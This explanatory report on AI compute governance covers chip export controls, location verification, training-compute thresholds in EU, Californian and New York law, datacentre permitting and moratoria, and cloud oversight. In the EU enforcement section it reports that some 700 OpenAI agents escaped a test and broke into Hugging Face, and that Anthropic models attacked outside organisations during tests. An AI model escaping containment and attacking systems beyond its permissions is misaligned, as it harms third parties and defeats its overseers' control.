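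Twelve million TPP is the equivalent of about 760 H100s. If each chip worked at the rate assumed earlier for a 20,000-chip cluster, they would need about two years to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's. The limit counts datacentres together if they work as a single pool, so splitting one training run between sites doesn't get around it. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected datacentres, enough to serve a finished model to many customers.

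The rule may be open to challenge in court. BIS now says that its 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" in China already covered some rentals, including those where a Chinese company uses most of a datacentre's computing power. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. BIS had also asked Congress for new powers over remote access, which suggests it doubted that its existing powers were sufficient.

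### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would provide those powers by letting the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled chips when that use could seriously threaten national security. The House has passed the bill, but it will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless the Senate acts first.

Three other bills have better prospects because congressional leaders have agreed to put them in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The last approval came on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both houses still have to vote on the package, and the president must sign it.

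- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips. An earlier version gave Congress 30 days to block individual licences.
- The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require a way of checking where exported AI chips are.
- The Match Act would have the government negotiate with allies over tighter limits on chipmaking machines, then impose the limits on foreign companies directly. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China. An earlier draft banned such servicing outright.

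Beijing objected in July that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A year ago, Nvidia had the White House's support when it successfully lobbied to have a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill, but it now has much less influence in Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would mostly write existing policy into law, since the administration already refuses to let China buy Blackwell chips. But a president could no longer change that policy alone, as Trump did with the H20 and the H200.

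### How to check where a chip is

The simplest form of location verification is the timed message that Belfield proposed for his chip register. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a challenge and gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there could not reply in less than about 25 milliseconds. Bad connections can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer.

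Checking a chip's location by timing its responses to trusted servers requires each chip to have a secret key that its owner cannot copy to another machine. Nvidia has built such keys into its datacentre chips since the H100, so a software update might be enough for those. Somebody also has to run the servers near the datacentres, keep a register of where each chip belongs, and investigate when a chip stops responding. The method is weakest near borders. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 kilometres from China, a distance that changes the response time by less than two milliseconds.

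Chipmakers used to argue that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. This weakens the technical objection, but a company's tool for its own customers does not replace checks by a party that doesn't sell chips.

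The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would let Commerce choose among several methods, including periodic audits, so it may not require timed messages. Commerce would have up to a year to impose the methods it chose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Commerce could address this by timing the audits randomly. No form of tracking will show who is renting a chip that has stayed where it should be, so Megaspeed could have passed every location check while serving Chinese customers from Malaysia.

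### What the controls have achieved

Nobody has a good count of smuggled chips. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on reported cases and other indirect evidence. Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*, and one group allegedly conspired to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars. Licensing decisions could matter more than smuggling, since the 880,000 chips that Commerce approved for sale are about six times the median estimate for a year of smuggling.

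China has much less computing power than the United States. In 2025 Epoch AI put China's share of the world's AI cluster performance at about 15%, against 75% for the United States. Those figures come from a list of known clusters that covered only 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to keep theirs secret. The figures also count chips by location, so chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia count towards Malaysia's share.

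Chinese models have stayed fairly close behind American ones despite the export controls. Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single index and measures how long China takes to match each American advance. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The best Chinese models are still some months behind in December 2026. The controls are not the only influence on this lag, since American developers also have more money and Chinese developers can shorten it by distilling American models. Test scores may also understate the American advantage, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of a model.

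The evidence on Chinese chip output is more favourable to the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them were 910Cs, which have about four-fifths of an H100's processing power, they would have added less than 1% to the world's AI compute. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, calculated that Huawei's total output of computing power would still fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. Kessler and McGuire both had a policy to defend, and outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output were much higher than Kessler's.

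Supporters conclude that the controls have delayed Chinese AI developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had always been the ban on advanced chips, not money. But his engineers trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China for about a year because of the gap in the 2022 rule. A stricter initial rule would presumably have caused a longer delay.

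Critics of the controls argue that they gave Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and he still argues that America benefits when the world builds its AI on American technology. Nvidia has a lot of revenue at stake, but Chinese companies that had preferred its chips did have to start buying from Huawei and writing software for Huawei's chips, and they may not come back. But Beijing had made chip self-sufficiency a national goal by 2015, so it would have paid for much of this shift anyway.

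Both views can be right, because they concern different parts of the policy. The ban on chips raises demand for Huawei's products, while the ban on chipmaking machines limits how many it can make. As long as Huawei can sell everything it produces, an H200 sold to China mostly adds to Chinese computing power and does little to reduce Huawei's sales. That would change if Chinese factories learned to make good chips in large numbers. The machine controls therefore look more valuable than the chip controls, and they depend most on the Dutch and Japanese governments.

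## Laws that count training compute

The chip rules are based on how fast a chip can work, while several other laws use compute thresholds, which are based on how much computation went into training a model. President Biden set one in an executive order in 2023, and the European Union, California and New York have since put them into legislation.

Developers can estimate training compute before a large run begins, because they have to plan the run in detail. Regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but as Belfield explains, governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, when someone may already have stolen or misused it. A high compute threshold also exempts most of the industry, because only a few companies can afford a frontier training run. Those companies do one only once or twice a year, and complying costs them little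 compared with the computing.

### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training data. To process one token, the model multiplies a number by each weight and adds up the results, which takes two operations per weight. Training then works backwards through the model to work out how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per weight.

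Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Austria's regulator arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That figure is nearly four times the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but 38% of the 10²⁶ FLOP that the American rules use. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

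Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those models the formula should count only the weights in use. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the EU's threshold, although V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

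The leading American developers no longer publish their training compute, so a regulator has to rely on the developer's own figure or demand the records behind it.

### The American order of 2023

Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, which also lets the president demand information from industry. A developer had to tell the government if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It had to report how it protected the training run and the weights from theft, who held the weights, and how the model had done in safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

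The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, whose owners had to report their location and total computing power. Running at 40% of its peak, a cluster of that size would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 29 days. A cluster of 29,000 H100s could complete the same run in 100 days and be well below the cluster threshold, so that threshold would have missed some of the runs that the model threshold covered.

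According to Belfield, no training run had reached 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2024, so the order mainly prepared for the next generation of models. It gave the government no power to stop a run or a release. The Cairo Review nevertheless describes it as important because it established that frontier models and large clusters were a matter for national security officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Trump did not need Congress's consent because Congress had never voted on the order.

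### The EU AI Act

The EU's law has two thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. A company that puts such a model on the European market must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model's weights are freely available, the company is exempt from most of the documentation but must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

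Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a model counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to:

- test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm
- report serious incidents without undue delay
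- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack

Developers that publish their model's weights are not exempt from these duties. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the duties apply until the Commission agrees. The Commission can also extend the duties to a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* include benchmark results and the number of business users.

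These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission explains that it can also demand access to a model or have it withdrawn from the market, but prefers to begin with informal talks. Amendments in July 2026 delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but not those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

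So far the Commission has used its power to request information. In late August it sent legally binding requests to some of the leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor released models. It also sent requests to more than 30 other companies, which had not published adequate summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

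In July about 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that act by themselves) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models also attacked outside organisations during tests. In the autumn the Commission asked both companies how many such incidents there had been, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that her officials had learned of some cases from the press. A duty to report is of little use if the company has not noticed the incident, and Virkkunen added that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

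The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Act exempts some research activities, so the companies may argue that it does not cover such tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks properly.

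### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after objections from the technology industry. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), SB 53 left out SB 1047's provisions on third-party audits.

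SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these developers must publish a report on each new model and protect whistleblowers. They must also tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

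Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and update it at least once a year. They must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models inside the company. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, according to PolicyRisk's *SB 53*.

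The law makes a large developer write its own safety plan and penalises it for breaking that plan, but sets no minimum standard of safety, so a company that promises less will find it easier to comply. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation while considering the bill. They also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The Hugging Face break-in may therefore not count as a reportable incident, since nobody was hurt, unless the models also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

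Outsiders cannot easily tell how well companies have complied, because the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. The state's technology department must also start reviewing the law's definitions each year, and could recommend a different threshold.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. The act has the same compute and revenue tests as SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

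| | US order of 2023 | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main compute threshold (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Other route to coverage or heavier duties | Large clusters; biological models | Designation by the Commission | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Covers developers above $500 million revenue |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
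| Maximum penalty | Those of the Defense Production Act | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

For a company with €50 billion in yearly turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. California could impose a similar penalty only for well over a thousand separate violations.

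### How well compute predicts capability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that rate continued, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed his order would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later, below even the EU's threshold. The estimate is uncertain, but a much slower rate would still leave a fixed threshold out of date within a few years.

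Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That price also falls when chips get cheaper or companies compete harder, so the estimate cannot show how quickly a training threshold goes out of date.

Developers can also improve results by using more compute when the model runs. A model like Llama 3.1 405B needs about two operations per weight, or 8 × 10¹¹, to produce each token. If it works through a problem in 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000, it uses 100 times as much compute. Models trained to reason in this way do much better on hard mathematics and programming. The extra compute does not count as training compute. The user often chooses how much of it to pay for, so the developer may not know in advance how capable the model will be in practice.

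Distillation creates another gap, because the compute used to train a large model doesn't normally count towards the total for a small model that learns from it. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

Companies also build on other developers' weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On a literal reading, a company could put 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP into improving Llama, more than the EU's threshold for a new model, and still not take on those duties. There is good reason for leniency, since thousands of businesses adapt models with very little compute. SB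 53 counts fine-tuning (further training on selected data) towards its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Thresholds can also catch too many models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) noted that only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk. But a 10²⁵ FLOP training run takes about 7 million H100-hours at the rates assumed above. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million, which many companies can afford. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

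France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It listed a review for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the threshold was still 10²⁵ in the official text of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

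A compute threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as developers build larger ones, while one meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The AI Act is mainly meant for the most advanced models, which supports France and Germany's request. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a rival releases a better one, so if the threshold were higher, the Commission would have to rely more on its power to designate smaller models.

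### A first filter, and the alternatives

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". It recommends using compute to choose which models to examine more closely, then testing what those models can do. It advises against using compute to decide directly whether a model is acceptable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also supports thresholds as an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance.

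This defence is convincing for the duties in the current laws. If a threshold catches a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork. A ban or a compulsory licence would need a better measure, because a mistake could keep a useful product off the market. The defence is also weaker when a threshold misses a model, because that model is then not selected for testing.

A spending test is one alternative. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, and the proposed FRONTIER Act also uses spending. A fixed sum buys more compute as chips get cheaper, so a spending test keeps up with the frontier without officials having to revise it. At $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But a company that owns its datacentres can dispute what the computing cost, and legislators have to decide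 whether salaries and failed experiments count.

Revenue is easier to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities. SB 53 uses it to spare small firms the heavier duties. But revenue is a much better measure of whether a company can afford regulation than of how dangerous its models are, since a well-funded start-up may have a lot of compute and no sales. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised $3 billion within a year without a product to sell.

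Testing a model's capabilities comes closest to measuring what legislators care about, but testers need a finished or nearly finished model and the developer's cooperation. By May 2026, before its enforcement powers began, the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on voluntary agreements with developers, had already tested the model.

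## Datacentres and the powers governments already hold over them

A company can write an algorithm or design a chip without permission, but a datacentre needs suitably zoned land, a grid connection, permits and usually water for cooling. Its owner often wants tax relief as well. Officials and regulated utilities controlled all of these long before anyone trained a large AI model, so existing government powers affect datacentres more than any other AI input. Those powers cover matters such as noise, water and electricity bills, but they don't cover what the machines compute.

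### One project from farmland to campus

Applied Digital's Polaris Forge 2, a $3 billion, 280-megawatt AI campus, is on the edge of Harwood, North Dakota, which has about 940 people. The company first considered the nearby city of Fargo but objected to its building and franchise fees, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Fargo could set its own terms, but it couldn't stop the company from building in Harwood, ten miles away.

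The Harwood project first needed the right zoning, and the city council rezoned 320 acres from agricultural to light industrial use in September 2025, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. The council could have stopped the project at that point by voting no. Residents had heard of the plan only about three weeks before the vote, and construction began the same month, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026). After that the town had much less leverage, because new local rules rarely cancel an approval that a developer already has.

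A campus of this size also needs a utility to supply it and a grid operator to confirm that the lines can carry the load. These bodies can delay a project for years if the grid needs upgrades. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, told six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large users. FERC left retail service, siting and rates to the states, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). States can set expensive terms. From January, Virginia will require 14-year commitments and up to $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt, or up to $420 million for a campus like Harwood's.

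State agencies issue most of the air and water permits, often under federal laws. The federal government has direct authority mainly when a project would fill protected wetlands, use federal land or take federal money. Many datacentres on private farmland do none of these, so the federal government has few ways to stop them or to help them if a local council opposes them.

North Dakota exempts the campus's servers and cooling systems from its 5% sales tax. A state that withdraws such a break may send developers elsewhere without forbidding anything. Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend its tax break for two years, and Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill because it would undermine projects already under way, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *As data centers flock to Georgia, state lawmakers haven’t pumped the brakes* (2025).

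### Washington tries to speed things up

President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments in January 2025 to find federal land that companies could lease for AI datacentres. Local zoning has much less force on federal land. President Trump replaced Biden's order in July 2025 with one that also speeds up federal permits for large datacentres and the power equipment they need. The Energy Department picked four of its own sites for datacentres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

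Congress has now gone further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which senators introduced in September 2026 after years of negotiation. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to take up the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and later passed it 62 to 33. The House passed it 249 to 176 on 1 December (KBFT's *Roll Call*, 2026), and Trump signed it two days later (White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). Most Democrats in Congress opposed it because of its effect on environmental protections, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*.

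The National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026) explains the main changes. Federal agencies involved in an environmental review must generally decide on any remaining permits within 90 days of the review's publication. Opponents generally have 150 days to sue. A court that finds the review faulty will normally send it back for correction but leave the approval in force. Since many datacentres need no federal review, these provisions will probably help them most by speeding up the pipelines, power plants and transmission lines that supply them.

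The act also tries to stop datacentres from raising other people's bills. Seven technology companies had pledged in March to prevent this, according to The National Law Review, but BAAJA makes it a legal duty. Utilities may not shift the extra cost of serving a new datacentre to other retail customers, and they must get financial guarantees or contributions before building what it needs. The rules cover sites that need more than 20 megawatts, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026).

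A rival bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, had passed the House by 417 to 3 in September. Financial Express' *Who pays for AI?* reports that Senator Chuck Schumer called it a "fraud" because it would have required states only to consider such rules.

*Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from datacentres under the act, $35 billion more than under existing policy. The estimate came a month before the bill became law, and FERC does not have to propose the detailed rule until March 2027. The act also leaves open who pays for new power lines between states, according to T&D World's *BAAJA to Change U.S. Energy Permitting, but Bottlenecks Remain*.

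BAAJA speeds up federal permits, but the law also protects the states' main way of slowing a datacentre project down. It confirms that states may charge datacentres more than other large customers, connect them later, or make them bring new power supplies.

### Moratoria and the votes of 3 November

Most moratoria on datacentres are temporary freezes on new applications. By March 2026, legislators in at least 11 states had proposed one, but no state had enacted one, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Cities and counties acted first, although their powers depend on the state. Hood County, Texas, dropped a proposed ban after a state senator threatened legal action and said the county had no authority to impose it.

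Four states (New York, Texas, Pennsylvania and Oregon) then acted within two months in the summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). The governors of New York and Texas did so without their legislatures, and they can lift the pauses themselves. Texas's environmental regulator stopped issuing datacentre permits in September and resumed on 17 November, two weeks after Governor Greg Abbott lost his bid for re-election. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause from 19 January.

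On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on datacentres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The consultancy Redbud counted at least 45. Datacentres lost almost everywhere, and more than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

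The measures varied widely in force. In Ohio, which had 21 of them, five towns, including Granville and Piqua, banned datacentres outright, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on datacentres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it (The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026)). Other votes were only advisory, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

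The industry's one win was in Harwood, where voters rejected a measure by 325 to 105 after the mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against it. The measure would have required independent reviews and public hearings for future large projects, but it would not have banned them or affected Polaris Forge 2. One councilman worried that Applied Digital would respond by taking its site out of the town, along with the tax revenue.

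### How much capacity opponents have stopped

The research group Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that opponents delayed or stopped in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune reports. It counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). These totals overstate the effect on AI because they combine delays with cancellations, and because developers often apply in several places for a datacentre they mean to build only once, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*.

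Audits of individual projects give much smaller numbers. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that more than 300 local moratoria and New York's state pause would probably delay only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts. It expects 38 gigawatts of new American capacity in 2027, so the delayed capacity equals about three weeks of construction at that rate.

Most moratoria do not affect the datacentres they target, either because they leave existing approvals in place or because they expire before a developer needs a new one. Michigan's 45 moratoria affect almost no planned capacity. The moratorium in Brownsville, Texas, does not apply to SpaceX's planned datacentre there because the city removed the land from its limits. A Pennsylvania township's moratorium did work, because the township adopted it before the developer NorthPoint had filed for the special permission it needed.

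The SemiAnalysis figure leaves out the Texas permit pause, although Texas matters more than any town. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that Hinojosa's pause would delay about 3 gigawatts if it lasted until September 2027. If the pauses continued for another year, the country would have about 170 gigawatts of datacentres at the end of 2029 instead of 177, a loss of 4%, or roughly three months of growth.

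Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* counts nine states where the governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause, with 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity. The pauses may block much less than that, because most of the candidates promised to lift them once new rules were ready, and developers will never build a large part of what they have announced. Rystad expects 121 gigawatts by the end of 2030, of which only about 19 gigawatts (16%) still needs approval.

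Shortages are a bigger obstacle. Goldman Sachs expects only about half the capacity due by 2028 to open on time, compared with 72% in the past. In its report for CNN, Goldman attributes the delays to a lack of building materials, chips and power equipment. While chips are scarce, delaying one datacentre may not reduce total computing capacity, because its chips can go into another.

Local opposition will probably change where datacentres go and what they pay, but have little effect on the pace of AI before 2028. The effect could be larger in the 2030s, because these forecasts cannot include projects that developers never propose because they expect opposition. A strict ban in Texas that also covered datacentres with their own power plants would be much more serious, and a SemiAnalysis author has said that such a rule would worry the firm.

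### Rules about what the machines compute

Applied Digital has leased 200 of Harwood's megawatts to a single customer, reportedly Oracle. That is enough to power about 160,000 H100s, based on the power use given earlier for a 20,000-chip cluster. Running at 40% of their peak, they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 18 days. Biden's 2023 order would have required the owner of such a cluster to report it, but no general federal reporting duty has replaced that requirement. The 25-megawatt limits in Ohio don't fill this gap, because a datacentre just below the limit could run about 15,000 H100s after allowing for cooling, enough to match GPT-4's training compute in under six weeks.

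A register of large clusters would restore that duty, and could also record who controls each cluster and how many chips of each type it has. Officials could check the owners' reports against planning files and electricity contracts, since a utility would know about any customer that needs 200 megawatts. Like Belfield's chip register, this register would not by itself show what anyone was training.

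Governments could also set security standards for the buildings where developers keep model weights. Researchers at RAND proposed five security levels in 2024, the highest of which should withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. Measures such as strict limits on who can enter or how much data can leave are much easier to include while a datacentre is being designed. Biden's order on federal land would have used the government's position as landlord to require such security and to make companies assess the national security risks of models they trained there.

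Customer checks apply to rented computing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and keep records of their addresses, payments and internet connections. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when Biden left office. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is meant to find Chinese companies rather than dangerous models.

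Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers could also verify what developers tell regulators and cut off those who break the rules. Providers already know from billing how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so they can work out the most computing the customer could have done. Power use and network traffic can help them tell whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and constantly exchange results, whereas the load from a finished model rises and falls with user demand.

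The provider cannot tell from any of this what a model has learned or whether it is dangerous. One customer might use 30,000 chips to train a single model, while another uses the same number for hundreds of small experiments. To find out more, the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data. Contracts and privacy laws usually restrict this, and some newer chips can keep code and data encrypted even during processing. Developers also have commercial reasons to object. Google rents computing power to Anthropic and competes with it, so Anthropic would not want Google's staff inspecting its training runs. A workload report to the regulator could avoid most of these problems by including only the customer's name, the total computing used and the dates.

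Customer checks also don't cover companies that train models in their own datacentres, such as Google and Meta. A regulator would have to rely on those companies' own reports, backed by audits. The checks work best for developers that rent computing capacity, like OpenAI and Anthropic.

A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could rent from several providers and stay below the reporting limit at each, or split a single training run between sites. Suppose two datacentres with 16,000 H100s between them train Llama 3.1 405B, each working on half of the data. After every step they have to exchange an adjustment for each of the 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each is 810 gigabytes. If a step covers 16 million tokens, it takes about six seconds, so the link has to carry about 1.1 terabits a second. One pair of modern optical fibres can carry over ten times as much. Google has said it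 trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several datacentres, and its researchers have since found ways to exchange results far less often.

The 2023 order counted only machines in a single datacentre, so it could have missed a split run of this kind until the model itself crossed the reporting threshold. A better register would add up all the machines one developer controls or rents.

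Computing work can also move abroad, where American rules on cloud providers may not apply to foreign companies. It can't move quickly if there is no spare capacity there, because a new datacentre typically takes 18 to 24 months to build. As long as the best chips are American, the US government could make the same reports and customer checks a condition of exporting those chips.

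## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the power to compel or own a developer

Controls on chips and datacentres do not determine what a customer may do with a finished model. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to settle that question with Anthropic, first by negotiation and then by threats.

### From a contract term to a blacklist

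American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's version came with a usage policy that allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Despite those limits, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

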